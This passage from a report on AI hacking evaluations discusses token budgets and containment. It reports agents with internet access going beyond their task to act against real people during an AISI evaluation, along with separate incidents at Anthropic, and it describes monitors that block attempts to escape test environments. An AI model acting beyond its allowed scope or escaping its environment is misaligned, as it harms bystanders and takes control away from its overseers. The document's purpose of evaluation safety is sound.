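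Forecasts are most useful for deciding where to spend money. If a plausible forecast crosses a safety threshold, the evaluator should pay for the long runs. A forecast that stays below the threshold is weaker grounds for skipping them, because its serious errors would come from capabilities that did not appear in the cheaper runs.

### Keeping long runs contained

A hacking agent that works for hours also has more chances to act outside its test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident, reported that August, in which agents took sustained action against real people during a hacking evaluation. AISI had given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they used it to go beyond the task. The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber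 evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. It was then able to resume most of its evaluation work. Anthropic had also paused external hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks after three incidents of its own, which it attributed to a misconfigured test environment. CNA reports that Anthropic resumed the tests with an automatic monitor that blocks attempts to escape the environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

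Larger budgets make such precautions more important. As an invented example, suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment once per 10 billion tokens on average. If all 355 runs of a 71-task suite use a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the chance of at least one attempt is about 8%. With 50 million tokens per run, it is 83%. The true rate surely varies with the model and the task, but an environment that has contained agents through many short runs may not have been seriously tested.

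The precautions can also change the results. An agent with restricted internet access may need more tokens to find information that a real attacker could look up, so budget curves from before and after the restriction may not be comparable. When a monitor ends a run, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the agent would have solved the task by legitimate means. Counting these runs separately from those that ran out of tokens would stop readers from mistaking a containment failure for a shortage of budget.
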